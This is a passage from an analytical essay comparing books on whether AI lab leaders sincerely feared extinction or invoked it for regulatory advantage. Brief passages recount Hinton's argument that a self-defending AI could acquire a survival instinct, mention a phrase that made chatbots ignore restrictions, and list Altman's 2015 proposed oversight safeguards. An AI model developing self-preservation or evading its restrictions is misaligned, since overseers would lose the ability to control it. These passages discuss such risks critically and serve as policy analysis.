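They then drew up a more ambitious plan. In a November 2024 interview, *The Race for AI Supremacy* (Hendrix, 2024), Olson described the planned organisation as a "global interest corporation", close to a charity or a United Nations body, with an ethics board of eminent outsiders. DeepMind approached Barack Obama and Al Gore, and some of those approached agreed to serve, though she did not say who. On the podcast Keen On America that month, she said the founders spent years with lawyers drafting the documents, and flew the entire staff to Scotland to announce that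 DeepMind would become a separate organisation. She said Google signed a term sheet, an outline of a deal, under which it would give the new body $15 billion over ten years.

During the pandemic Google changed its mind. Olson assumes that Sundar Pichai, its chief executive, told Hassabis, but she does not know. She could not remember whether Hassabis told staff in April 2020 or April 2021. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) confirms the later date and adds that an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would now review DeepMind's work. Singh was summarising a *Wall Street Journal* story, probably Olson's own, since she worked there and was the first to report the plan. His article therefore settles the date but does not independently confirm the rest.

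The founders had wanted outsiders to control Google's most powerful technology, but Google's executives ended up in charge of the founders. The plan was partly self-interested. Legg told Olson that the founders wanted to keep some control in case a very powerful AGI became a threat, and Hassabis and Suleyman had meant to choose the original board themselves. The plan would have moved authority from Google's shareholders to people the founders trusted, at Google's expense. This would have limited Google, but nobody outside the arrangement would have had a vote.

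In 2023, after ChatGPT caught Google unprepared, Pichai merged DeepMind with Google Brain, the company's other AI lab, and put Hassabis in charge of both. Hassabis told his staff that the reason was AGI's power to transform society. Olson thinks the real purpose was to help a panicking Google beat its competitor. Legg no longer regretted DeepMind's failure to leave Google, and said that Google's success now mattered a great deal to DeepMind's mission.

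### Altman among the senators

Olson's account of the Senate hearing of 16 May 2023 emphasizes different details from Hao's. In her telling, Altman wins the senators over by agreeing with them. When Josh Hawley asked whether AI would intensify the fight for people's attention online, Altman said it was something to worry about. When Dick Durbin complained about internet platforms, Altman said he was unhappy with them too. The senators were used to executives such as Zuckerberg hiding behind technical terms, and they liked the change. One of them asked Altman whether he would like to be the regulator himself, and he replied that he liked the job he had.

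Olson told Hendrix that most heads of private companies try to avoid regulation, but Altman leans towards authority and controversy so that "he can inoculate himself against any potential challenges" later. She traces the habit to his school in St Louis. When a Christian group stayed away from his talk about gay pupils, he went to the head teacher and demanded that the school mark them absent. She took the senator's offer as a sign of how much lawmakers depend on Silicon Valley.

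Olson's claim about Altman's intent fits his behaviour at the hearing, but she infers it from his character, and a man who enjoys the company of powerful people would behave in much the same way without any plan. Extinction plays almost no part in her account. The exchanges she reports are about the present harms of privacy, manipulation and attention, and Altman disarmed the senators by conceding the point each time.

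In July 2023 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, began investigating whether OpenAI had broken the law in making ChatGPT. Two months earlier, Altman had supposedly drawn Washington's attention away from products already on sale. Olson calls the investigation the biggest threat he had yet faced from a regulator. In her account, it was why he objected so strongly that autumn to the paper by Helen Toner, a board member. Hao also describes him confronting Toner.

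### "A Vague Sense of Doom"

Chapter 14 is Olson's main discussion of the extinction-risk framing. It opens in March 2023, when Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. Yudkowsky was a self-taught researcher whose website, LessWrong, had spread fear of AI. The same month, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit co-founded by the early DeepMind investor Jaan Tallinn, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause. Almost 34,000 people signed it. By the end of the year, about 22 per cent of Americans in one survey expected AI to cause human extinction within 50 years.

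Olson argues that all this was good for business, since a technology powerful enough to end civilisation must be powerful enough to improve a company's sales. Investment in start-ups making generative AI products rose from about $5 billion in 2022 to more than $21 billion in 2023. She writes that the more Altman talked about danger, for instance to Congress, the more money he attracted, but her example, Microsoft's $10 billion, came in January 2023, four months before he testified. ChatGPT's success explains the investment boom at least as well. Her argument works better for Anthropic, which had made safety its selling point and by the end of 2023 had raised $2 billion from Google and $1.3 billion from Amazon.

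Olson then asks why so much money went to long-term AI safety and so little to scrutinizing existing systems. She separates an "AI safety" camp, in which she places Altman and Amodei, from an "AI ethics" camp led by researchers such as Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who had warned that language models reproduce racial and sexual stereotypes. European Digital Rights, a network that campaigns against facial recognition and biased algorithms, had $2.2 million to spend in 2023, and the AI Now Institute in New York had less than $1 million a year. In 2021 the Future of Life Institute received $25 million from one cryptocurrency magnate, Vitalik Buterin, which Olson says was more than the yearly budgets of all the ethics groups combined.

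Buterin's money was a single gift, not a yearly budget. Spread over five years, it would come to $5 million a year, still more than those two groups had between them but perhaps not more than the whole field had. The comparison also leaves out university departments. The difference was still large, though. An ethics researcher in Britain told Olson about living on two-year grants when a technology company would have paid ten times as much.

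Olson's explanation is effective altruism. She traces the idea to the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit, who held that people not yet born matter as much as those alive now. On this view, if someone leaves broken glass on the ground and a child steps on it in a hundred years, the injury is as bad as one today. Olson includes a calculation of how many future people there might be. If the population settles at 11 billion and people live to 88 on average, about 125 million are born each year. If humanity lasts as long as a typical mammal species, it has 800,000 years left, and 100 trillion people are still to come.

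From this she concludes that even a 0.00001 per cent chance of extinction is an infinitely large problem, because the loss is in effect infinite, and that world poverty is negligible by comparison. Her own figures don't support that. A 0.00001 per cent chance of losing 100 trillion lives is an expected loss of 10 million, which is a great many but hardly enough to make poverty negligible. She could reply that some advocates also count billions of future digital minds.

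A bigger problem is that the donors' advisers didn't think the chance was tiny. Olson reports that Ajeya Cotra, who helped Open Philanthropy choose its grants, put it at between 20 and 30 per cent. At 20 per cent, the expected number of deaths among people alive today is 1.6 billion, which is enough to justify spending money on the risk without invoking Parfit or the distant future. Cotra may have been badly wrong, but an adviser who believed her figure would have recommended much the same grants under ordinary ethics. Olson therefore gives the philosophy too much weight relative to the forecast.

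Olson is more convincing about why effective altruism appealed to rich engineers. The movement advised graduates to earn as much as they could and give it away, which let billionaires believe they were curing poverty rather than helping to cause it. Her cautionary example is Sam Bankman-Fried, who put $500 million into Anthropic and promised $1 billion for humanity's long-term prospects. After his cryptocurrency exchange collapsed, he agreed with a reporter that his talk of ethics had mostly been a front. He is the book's clearest case of someone using moral language as cover, but he did not run an AI laboratory, and his admission is not evidence about the people who did.

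Olson writes that Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for Open Philanthropy, was also helping to pay policy staff in Washington, including in two offices that were drafting AI rules and favoured licensing. In September 2023 Blumenthal and Hawley proposed a bill that would have required licences. Olson says that OpenAI and Anthropic could have afforded them, while smaller rivals would have struggled. This is Stigler's barrier to entry, but she doesn't estimate what a licence would cost or say which rivals it would have stopped. Earlier in the chapter she says that the safety camp tended to ask Congress for light regulation. She doesn't say whether Altman wanted light rules or licences.

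Olson thinks the EU resisted the panic partly because it had few large AI companies to put pressure on its politicians. Margrethe Vestager, the competition commissioner, thought extinction unlikely and discrimination a bigger danger, and the AI Act dealt with uses such as credit scoring and face recognition. The contrast with Washington seems to be weak support for the effect claim, because the EU had been working on its law for two years before the warnings began and already had a text to defend. It would probably have ended up with stricter rules than the United States even if nobody had mentioned extinction.

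### Does the book make the intent claim?

*Supremacy* mostly makes a claim about effects rather than intentions. In the prologue, Olson writes that both the utopian and the apocalyptic stories about AI draw attention away from less obvious threats, such as racism and the collapse of creative industries. She does not say in that passage that anyone is doing this on purpose.

Olson goes further in two places in Chapter 14. In one, she says that Altman wanted regulators to let OpenAI keep building larger models and keep its training methods secret, and that, luckily for him, the warnings of doom had done an excellent job of distracting politicians. She does not say that he gave the warnings for that purpose, though many readers will take it that way.

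In the other, she writes that Moskovitz's spending on lobbying looked like a diversion. He had close ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, and rules on bias, transparency and misinformation would have threatened those companies' business. This comes closer to accusing someone of intent, but she hedges it and directs it at a donor. Her own figures also count against it, because Open Philanthropy was already spending $2 million on long-term AI research in 2015, when OpenAI had barely begun and Anthropic did not exist.

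Olson is more direct about OpenAI's secrecy. The company said it withheld details of its models to keep that information from criminals, yet in 2019 it had released GPT-2, an early language model, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. She concludes that Altman probably wanted to hide the details from competitors and from copyright holders who might sue. Her suspicion is reasonable, but the safety motive she questions is preventing misuse, not extinction.

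Olson's best-known remark on motive was about how the two men came to depend on Google and Microsoft, not about what they told governments. Just after telling Hendrix that their noble ambitions gave way to those partnerships, she said, "I don't see any real Machiavellian intent for either of these figures". In the same conversation she said that Altman courts officials to protect himself. These statements are consistent if she means that neither man planned to betray his ideals, and that Altman still manages regulators to suit his company.

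Olson again denied seeing any "malintent" when she appeared on Keen On America, where she also called the last quarter of the book "almost like a polemic". That may explain why chapter 14 hints at more than she was willing to say aloud. The book's insider testimony doesn't confirm what she hints at. A former OpenAI manager says in chapter 15 that it helps with regulators if people expect the company to bring prosperity. Hao's clearest remark about Altman and regulation was also about promises of abundance, and neither author has a source who says the same about warnings of extinction.

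### Olson and Hao compared

Olson and Hao disagree about why the companies changed. Olson thinks the ideals were genuine and that the cost of computing eroded them. Hao shows OpenAI's founders discussing from the start how useful a promise of openness would be, and she thinks wanting control was part of their creed. Olson's explanation fits DeepMind better. Its founders accepted a lower price to get their board and then spent years trying to free themselves from the buyer, which is hard to explain if the ideals were only for show. Hao's explanation fits OpenAI better, because the correspondence she cites shows calculation before Microsoft's money was involved. Both think better people would not have been enough to prevent the change. Olson told Hendrix that, in the world as it is, this may always have been "the inevitable outcome".

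Olson and Hao are closer in their accounts of belief. Both describe the pursuit of AGI as a kind of religion, and one of Olson's interviewees, a former effective altruist raised as a Southern Baptist, called it "rapture for nerds". Hao writes that effective altruism "made for the perfect Silicon Valley ideology" when it reached San Francisco, where there was new wealth alongside visible poverty. Olson explains its appeal to the rich in much the same way. But while Hao describes executives who perform a myth and partly come to believe it, Olson thinks they live in a bubble and overlook the side effects of their work because the goal matters so much to them. She heard of DeepMind managers who expected that they would soon no longer need to raise money because AGI would abolish the economy.

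Fearing that AGI will kill everyone is different from believing that it is coming, and Olson is careless about who holds that fear. She calls Altman a supporter of effective altruism, though Hao found that people close to him could not tell which side he was on. Olson has more interesting evidence about Hassabis. She writes that in DeepMind's early years he did not share the growing fear that superintelligent machines might destroy humanity, and that he was grateful for Tallinn's and Musk's money but did not accept their predictions. When Musk said that people might need to escape to Mars, Hassabis joked that the AI would follow them there. But in May 2023 he signed the extinction statement. He may well have changed his mind over ten years as the systems improved, but Olson doesn't say when or why.

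The third difference between Hao and Olson is in how they treat Google and Microsoft. Hao writes mainly about OpenAI, with Microsoft as its backer. In Olson's story, Google and Microsoft are the winners, and she calculated that the six largest technology companies gained $8 trillion in market value in the two years after ChatGPT appeared. Chapter 14 describes no lobbying by either company, though as the winners they ought to be the first suspects in any case of capture. In that chapter, Altman, his staff in Europe and a philanthropist influence policy, while Google and Microsoft only take the profits. Olson mentioned the industry's "army of lobbyists" to Hendrix but gave no example from 2023.

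The chapter also has nothing on what Hassabis asked any government to do, though he is one of the book's two heroes and was running Google's AI research during the policy turn. Olson told Hendrix that Hassabis and Altman had founded their companies worried "not about killer robots, but about this corporate control of AI". If that was still his main worry in 2023, he had reason to ask ministers for limits on companies like Google, but if he had come to see Google's interests as DeepMind's, as Legg had, he had reason to ask for rules that Google could easily meet. Olson had the sources to find out which was true, but her account of him in 2023 is almost entirely about the race to catch up with ChatGPT.

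## Books that describe the executives as sincere or divided

Olson says almost nothing about what Hassabis wanted from governments in 2023. Hassabis's biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, says more and thinks Hassabis is sincerely concerned about safety. Keach Hagey and Garrison Lovely admire their subjects less, but neither thinks fear of AI began as a sales pitch. All three have to explain why people who called AI a mortal danger went on to build it.

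### Each laboratory founded to be safer than the last

Mallaby starts his explanation with the companies' origins. He told the political scientist Yascha Mounk, in *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*, that Hassabis and Shane Legg met at a lecture on safety before they founded DeepMind in 2010. Five years later Musk and Altman planned OpenAI as a more responsible rival, in what Mallaby calls "a competitive safety thing". Staff who thought OpenAI was not safe enough left to found Anthropic. Musk, who had told people for a decade that AI terrified him, then started another company, xAI.

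Mallaby said at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series* that he had expected to need tact to bring up the atomic bomb, but the founders brought it up themselves. Altman mentions that he shares a birthday with Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the bomb. Hassabis told Mallaby with pleasure that the physicist Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction at a pedestrian crossing near DeepMind's first office.

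A man who compares himself with Oppenheimer admits to a fear but also flatters himself, so Hao could use the same anecdotes for her own case. The repeated foundings are better evidence of sincerity, though they also serve a commercial purpose. A new laboratory has to give scientists a reason to leave a richer one, and saying that the richer one can't be trusted helps. Mallaby notes that when OpenAI's founders were hiring Ilya Sutskever from Google, they assured one another by email that he agreed Google was not virtuous.

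Mallaby also noticed that people smiled, and sometimes laughed, while lecturing on human annihilation. He attributes this to the absurdity of the subject. A sceptic would say that they didn't believe it, and their expressions alone can't show which explanation is right.

His own views probably affected his judgement here, since he had come to find the fear of AI reasonable and so needed less persuading that other people felt it. He began the project thinking that machines had no instinct for survival and so no reason to dominate anyone. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for his work on neural networks, talked him out of this over two hours in a Toronto kitchen. Hinton argued that the owner of a powerful AI will worry about cyberattacks on it and, because humans are too slow to direct the defence, will let the AI defend itself, which will give it something like a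 survival instinct.

### Competition as the explanation

None of the founders' safeguards worked as they had hoped. The Wire, an Indian news site, lists the failures that Mallaby records, including those of the outside panel that reviewed DeepMind's health work, OpenAI's non-profit board, the Bletchley summit, and Hassabis's hope for an international body, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, to oversee the last steps to AGI. Mallaby also had leaked documents on DeepMind's three-year negotiation for independence from Google. In Brunswick Review's *Can a Great Person Be Good?*, he says that by the end of the story Hassabis can offer only the assurance that he is a good person and will steer responsibly, which Mallaby does not find very reassuring.

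His evidence that private safeguards failed is clearer than his evidence that public ones did. He praises Britain's AI Security Institute, which once found a phrase that made any leading chatbot ignore its restrictions. The institute told the companies, and they fixed the flaw. It can't stop a company from releasing a model, but it has outlasted every board in his book that was meant to restrain a company.

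Mallaby blames competition for the failures. In Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41*, he explains that Hassabis originally expected a single laboratory to build AGI for everyone, testing each step as often as it liked. This seemed plausible in 2010, when AI could not recognise a picture of a cat and its believers could all fit into one conference. While DeepMind led, Hassabis could spend four years predicting the shapes of proteins. Then, in November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which Mallaby says it rushed out because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release something similar. Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is war." Mallaby thinks that individuals had real control over AI's direction until that year and have had much less since.

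He calls this a collective action problem. Suppose two laboratories can each spend six months testing a model or release it at once. Each does better by releasing at once, whatever the other does, so both release and end up worse off than if both had waited. A rule that made both wait would therefore benefit both. The problem is harder with ten laboratories, because two careful ones achieve little if the other eight release at once.

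Mallaby says Hassabis would love government rules that restrained everybody and would accept being bound by them, but does not want to hold himself back while competitors get ahead. A frightened executive in this position would keep building while asking for such rules, which looks hypocritical but is consistent. This is the best explanation in any of the books for why the people racing hardest in May 2023 were also asking for limits.

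An executive who wanted protection from newcomers might ask for much the same rules as a sincere one. The two would disagree about a rule that ended their own laboratory's lead. Competition explains why a company keeps building but not which rules its chief executive asks for, because asking for a stricter rule that applies to everyone gives no rival an advantage.

People who said they feared the result of competition in AI also helped create it. Musk and Altman set up OpenAI because they did not want Google to develop artificial general intelligence first, and Anthropic's founders added another competitor when they left OpenAI. They made these choices when the race was much less fierce. Mallaby argues that if Hassabis resigned to become a professor at Princeton, somebody else would run Google DeepMind and the world would be no safer. He is probably right, but the head of every laboratory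 can make the same argument for staying.

### Hassabis and governments in 2023

In March 2023 Hassabis did not sign the open letter calling for a six-month pause. The philosopher John Gray, in *AI will dissolve civilisation as we know it*, thinks Hassabis was right not to sign, because nobody could enforce a global ban. *Ground zero for AI safety* (Perrigo, 2025) describes how Hassabis, Altman and Dario Amodei went to Downing Street that May to discuss AI with the prime minister, Rishi Sunak.

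Mallaby adds that Hassabis suggested the Bletchley summit to Sunak, proposing that Britain host a conference on AI safety and invite the Chinese, since the race crossed borders and national rules could not stop it. Hassabis also encouraged the national safety institutes that Britain, the United States and other countries then set up, and a DeepMind scientist became chief scientist of Britain's. Mallaby says Hassabis prefers to work behind the scenes and avoid public fights. In July 2026 Hassabis publicly proposed an American-led standards body, but only after months of private briefings, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

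Mallaby does not say who told him that the summit was Hassabis's idea. If it was Hassabis, the story needs support from Sunak's side, because several people often claim credit for a successful conference. Mallaby is also slightly inaccurate in calling Bletchley the first public policy response to ChatGPT. The White House had obtained its voluntary commitments in July, and Biden had signed his executive order two days before the summit opened.

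If the story is true, it supports both sides. An executive who wanted to use China as an excuse for avoiding rules would be unlikely to ask for the Chinese to be invited. But a company also risks little by proposing a conference. Bletchley placed no binding duty on Google, and Mallaby himself says it produced no concrete result. The story also shows how easily Hassabis could reach the prime minister, and that access would matter to the effect claim even if he was sincere. The concept artists in Hao's book could not keep their appointments with congressional staff, while the head of Google's AI laboratory could suggest to a government how to respond to AI.

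Mallaby describes a motive for Google too, though he counts it in the company's favour. He told Faster, Please! that Google's search business made so much money that senior people worried about antitrust action and cared at least as much about staying socially acceptable as about earning more. He thinks this made Google respect society's limits, and he would rather it built AGI than Meta, whose chief executive he considers the most purely commercial of the large builders. But a company that fears antitrust cases has good reason to appear helpful when officials turn their attention to a new technology. Mallaby does not consider whether Hassabis's sincerity was useful to Google in this way.

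He is least detached on open-weight models, and thinks governments should forbid the most powerful ones. His reason is that a company can cut off a criminal who uses a model on its servers but cannot take back a model the criminal has downloaded. His example is a recent theft of Mexican government data, in which the hackers used Anthropic's Claude and the companies shut them out after noticing the misuse. He blames the survival of open-weight models partly on lobbying by the American firms that make them.

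When Mallaby described Hassabis's CERN proposal to Mounk, he listed a ban on large open models as its first element. He did not make clear whether the ban was Hassabis's idea or Mallaby's own. The safety argument for the ban is serious, but the ban would also remove a cheap substitute for what Google sells, which is one of the benefits Stigler said an industry seeks from regulation.

### What thirty hours with Hassabis can show

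Mallaby persuaded Hassabis to give him access by telling him that somebody would write a book about him anyway, and that a man whose technology would disrupt people's lives should explain why he was building it. They met about once a month, often for two hours in an upstairs room of a London pub. Mallaby also interviewed around a hundred other people, but not Altman. He let Hassabis comment on the manuscript without promising to change anything, and he kept the chapter on Hassabis's attempts to leave Google even though Hassabis disliked it.

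Mallaby describes Hassabis as motivated chiefly by curiosity. Hassabis's mother gave him a religious upbringing, and he speaks of science as a way of getting closer to whatever intelligence designed the universe. Mallaby writes that his goal "is scientific enlightenment, not money or power". The Council on Foreign Relations, where Mallaby is a fellow, quotes that line in *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*.

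At the launch, Mallaby told a story to show that he had not uncritically accepted what Hassabis told him. A publisher he knew, who had no technical training, had met Hassabis at a children's party and advised him to make two AI systems compete. Hassabis said it was a very good idea, although his company was already famous for systems that learn by playing against themselves. The story suggests that Hassabis has good manners, but it doesn't show whether he believes AI might kill everyone, or what he wanted from Sunak.

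Mallaby's account of DeepMind's sale to Google complicates the case that its founders were sincere. Olson says that talks with Facebook collapsed because Zuckerberg would not accept an ethics board. Mallaby says Hassabis went to dinner with Zuckerberg mainly to put pressure on Google. After Zuckerberg praised AI, Hassabis mentioned augmented reality and 3-D printing, and Zuckerberg was just as excited about those. Hassabis concluded that Zuckerberg did not see why AI was special. Both accounts may be true, but if Mallaby's gives the main reason, the founders' decision to accept a lower price is weaker evidence of concern for safety than it seemed in Olson's book.

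Several reviewers think Mallaby was too kind. The Wire says his admiration sometimes becomes advocacy, that he draws Altman with less nuance than Hassabis, and that he treats Suleyman's departure from DeepMind as settled. It also says he gives little space to the writers and artists whose work trained the models. The Chip Letter's *The Infinity Man* says that nearly 400 pages without much controversy leave readers feeling that Hassabis can be trusted. Mallaby himself told Mounk that Hassabis is "by far the most relatable, normal, and reassuring figure in the field".

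The Critic's *DeepMind delusion* (2026) is harsher. It criticizes Mallaby for never asking whether Hassabis believes in AGI or is merely good at selling it, and cites Suleyman's dismay at how easily Hassabis could dissemble in front of employees. Suleyman has a grievance, but he worked beside Hassabis for years, and his testimony is the strongest reason in the book to doubt Hassabis's own account. The suggestion that Hassabis doesn't believe in AGI is less plausible. He was pursuing it when almost nobody would fund it, and sold half of DeepMind to Peter Thiel for $2 million because he had no other investor.

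The interviewer at Faster, Please! put it to Mallaby that Google had given him access so that readers would trust Hassabis, yet he had come away less confident that AI would go well. Mallaby replied that he believes Hassabis is good, but that whether he can do good is a separate question. He said DeepMind had hoped for a story about a reasonable man and got one, but "there are limits to the consequences of that reasonableness". This is a fair defence of the book, and Digitopoly's *Book review* (2026) supports it, finding that neither Google nor OpenAI comes out looking better on its public obligations. Mallaby's case for competition doesn't depend on his liking for Hassabis, since it would apply equally to a worse man.

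### Hagey's divided Altman

Hagey's *The Optimist* traces Altman's ideas to two people who came to hold opposite views, Thiel and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Thiel backed both DeepMind and Altman's first venture fund. Altman took from him the idea that progress outside computing had stalled for decades and that ambitious people should work on hard technologies such as nuclear fusion. Yudkowsky, whose research institute Thiel had also funded, argued that a superhuman AI would not be friendly to people unless its makers took great care. In early 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

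The book opens with a dinner in Los Angeles in November 2023, shortly before OpenAI's board fired Altman. Thiel warned Altman that Yudkowsky had persuaded half the company that AI might kill everyone, and told him to take this more seriously as a threat to his position. Altman had heard this before and was not very worried.

Six months earlier he had told senators that AI could do significant harm to the world. At the dinner, he treated fear of AI as something his employees felt and he had to manage. This makes it hard to see him as frightened in the way Sutskever was, but it doesn't prove that his testimony was insincere, since he could have thought that the danger was real and that his staff were overwrought. Hagey treats the fear as a real early influence, but she thinks he is driven by confidence that technology improves life, which her title reflects, and by a love of speed and large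 deals.

Hagey's explanation of Altman's turn to Washington starts well before ChatGPT. His father worked on affordable housing, and Altman thought about running for governor of California in 2017. Someone with that history would have enjoyed the Senate hearing whether or not he was promoting a licensing proposal. Olson thinks he courts officials to protect himself later. Hagey's explanation depends less on calculation, but a long-standing wish to be close to government would also have made him better at influencing it.

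Altman recommended Hagey's book, but Gary Marcus, who testified alongside him at the Senate, argues in *Two Years Ago Today in AI History* that Hagey's and Hao's reporting on why the board fired Altman is further evidence that he can't be trusted. The board's complaint, however, was about his candour with its own members. Someone who misleads his directors might also mislead senators, but neither Hagey nor Hao reports Altman privately calling extinction a useful story.

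### Lovely's case against a Big Tech conspiracy

Lovely is the hardest of the three to suspect of favouring the companies, because he writes from the left and wants them to stop. In December 2024 he published an essay on the theory that large technology firms had promoted fear of extinction to advertise their products or put off regulation. Critics on the left had popularised the theory, and the Republican politicians Ted Cruz and JD Vance had since taken up versions of it.

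Lovely tested the claim that talk of extinction was good for business by collecting what the leaders of the largest technology companies had said about it. Their companies had gained enormously from the AI boom. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train large models, rose in value from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in two years. If the claim were true, these leaders should have been repeating such talk.

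| Executive | What he said about the danger |
|---|---|
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft (2023) | Not at all worried about AGI arriving |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta (2016) | Fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid |
| Jeff Bezos, Amazon (2018) | The idea of an AI overlord was overhyped |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia (2023) | Had never worried, and compared AI to a microwave oven |
| Tim Cook, Apple (2023) | Called for regulation but did not answer the question about extinction |
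| Sundar Pichai, Google (2023) | Humanity could at some point lose control of the technology |

Musk was the only current head of a very large technology firm to call AI an existential risk outright. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed the 2023 statement, but his superior was dismissive.

Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers* describes a 2014 dinner at which Zuckerberg and several of his researchers, including Yann LeCun, tried to persuade Musk to stop talking about the dangers of AI. Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook might do the world harm. At least one large company therefore expected such warnings to bring unwelcome regulation. LeCun later became one of the most vocal critics accusing AI executives of spreading fear to capture regulators.

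Lovely's second argument is that the founders of the specialised AI laboratories were talking about extinction years before they had anything to sell, and he thinks what they said then is close to what they believed. Altman, for example, wrote about it in a blog post in early 2015. An employee at one of the companies, who had discussed the subject privately with nearly everyone relevant, told Lovely, "Usually it's quite a genuine concern." The employee is anonymous and had reason to think well of colleagues, but the remark matched what Lovely had found in his own reporting.

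Lovely's third argument is that the industry fights most actual regulation. Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed SB 1047, the California safety bill of 2024. He thinks investors, lawyers and the threat of regulation gave the laboratories' leaders reasons to sound more cheerful as the laboratories grew, and he points out that even Amodei had begun to emphasise the benefits. If warnings of doom attracted favourable rules, executives should have kept giving them as regulation approached.

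Together these arguments refute the idea of a plot by Big Tech as a whole, but they are less effective against the narrower claim about the intent of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Huang's remarks about microwaves are not evidence about Altman. Firms in one industry often want different rules. Nvidia sells chips to almost everyone and Meta released open-weight models, so neither had any use for licensing. Microsoft could also benefit from its stake in OpenAI, regardless of what Nadella told a journalist.

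The third argument can even support a charge of capture. Carpenter and Moss think that firms more often weaken rules than use them to keep out competitors, so a company that praises regulation in general but fights a particular bill behaves much as they would expect. Its resistance is evidence against the theory that it wanted strict rules to shut out rivals, but not against the theory that it wanted to look responsible while avoiding strict rules.

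When Lovely posted the essay online, one reader made a related objection, writing that Altman's record was entirely consistent with playing up the risk of extinction to win money and support for OpenAI, then playing it down once that was more advantageous. Lovely largely agreed. He called OpenAI probably the biggest winner from the hype and said he might write about the best evidence for that view. But he guessed that Altman had believed what he wrote in 2015, since Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had come out the year before and the opinion was unsurprising for someone like Altman. Lovely's defence therefore applies better to the executives as a group than to Altman.

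In *Obsolete*, Lovely focuses on the system executives work in rather than on what they feel. He argues that the usual problem of AI safety, getting machines to do what people want and getting people to want the right things, leaves out two layers. The first is economic, because without regulation competitors will make their systems only as safe as helps them compete. The second is geopolitical, because fear of foreign rivals feeds a race to the bottom. He does see manipulation in AI policy, but he sees it in talk of China, because he thinks people often invoke foreign rivals cynically.

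Mallaby would agree with most of this, but not with Lovely's remedy. He wants a treaty with China and an agency that can veto unsafe models, and would let the laboratories carry on under supervision. Lovely wants them to stop trying to replace human labour, and takes hope from the Nuclear Freeze movement, which he credits with turning Ronald Reagan towards arms control. He also refuses to choose between concern about extinction and concern about present harms. He sees lost work and lost control as results of the same project, a machine that produces labour for whoever owns it. Jacobin notes the odd alliances that AI has already produced, with Musk and a large service workers' union on one side and Nancy Pelosi and the investor Marc Andreessen on the other.

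Lovely's position counts against the view that extinction talk serves the companies, because the policy he draws from it would end their main business. But Yandle's Baptists also helped the bootleggers without meaning to. If a government listens to people like Lovely but finds a halt too drastic, and settles for a licence that OpenAI and Google can easily obtain, his warnings will have helped the firms he wants to stop.

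## Whether the executives believed their own warnings

Lovely's argument that the founders were sincere depends on what they said before they had anything to sell, and the record of that is uneven. Shane Legg's statements are the earliest, and he had the least to gain from them. Altman left far more, but he wrote much of the 2015 material to Elon Musk, whose money and help he wanted. Hassabis left very little.

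### Before the companies had products

Fear of superhuman AI is older than the companies. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good proposed that machines would one day be clever enough to improve themselves and would then far surpass human intelligence. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues started from this "intelligence explosion" in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, and their institute existed to stop it from ending in catastrophe.

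Legg defended his doctoral thesis in Lugano in June 2008, two years before he helped found DeepMind. The university's notice (USI, *Machine Super Intelligence*, 2008) describes a study of AIXI, a purely theoretical agent that combines an ideal method of prediction with an ideal method of choosing what to do. Most of the thesis is mathematics, but it ends with the wider implications of superintelligence (Legg, *Machine super intelligence*, 2008).

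In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, answered an emailed questionnaire about the dangers of AI. He called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second. Asked how likely badly made AI was to cause human extinction, he put the chance of this happening within a year or so of human-level AI at maybe 5 per cent, maybe 50, and said nobody had a good estimate. He thought too few people were aware of the problem. He also worried that large companies or governments might start an arms race once they began to panic in secret.

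DeepMind was then a year old and had no product, and no legislature was about to regulate it. Legg's answers could have pleased investors, since Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, two of DeepMind's early backers, were interested in the subject. But another of his answers to the questionnaire suggests that his beliefs were already compatible with his self-interest. Asked whether researchers should make AI provably safe before trying to build it, Legg called this a chicken-and-egg problem, because nobody could make a thing safe without knowing how it would work. Many scientists would agree, but the view was also convenient for someone who had just started a company to build AI.

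The early evidence about Hassabis is much thinner. He and Legg met at a lecture on safety, but attending it shows only curiosity, and Olson reports that Hassabis did not share the growing fear of superintelligence in DeepMind's first years. The 2015 meeting of DeepMind's ethics board adds little, because the founder who gave a private warning there was Suleyman, and he warned about jobs rather than human survival. Mallaby told Mounk that Suleyman warned Google's leaders that people who lost their jobs to AI would come after its makers with pitchforks. Eric Schmidt of Google replied that new jobs always replace old ones.

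### Altman's two posts

In early 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, published *Machine intelligence, part 1*. Hao quotes its first sentence, which calls superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. A few lines above that sentence, Altman explained that he had planned to publish only the second post, about what to do, and added this one, about why people should be afraid, after a few friends read his drafts.

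Altman used the second post to call for regulation, so his best-known warning of extinction was the preface to a request for rules, written eight years before he testified to the Senate. He linked the warning directly to regulation, though he did so in public and had no AI company at the time. Dataconomy's *Y Combinator's Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015) dates the second post to the first week of March. Its headline implies that calls to regulate AI were already common and that the journalist was tired of them.

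Altman, in *Machine intelligence, part 2*, asked the American government and every other government to regulate superhuman AI, in the American case through a new agency. He wanted governments to do five things:

- watch for groups that were training such a system, and have companies show regulators periodically what their systems could do, without disclosing how they worked;
- require safeguards beyond a certain point, such as computers with no outside connection, human approval of each round of self-improvement, and outside review of some of the code;
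- require the first superhuman system to do no harm to humanity, to detect rival systems, and otherwise to have no effect on the world;
- give plenty of research money to groups that complied;
- work out a longer-term plan for living alongside such machines.

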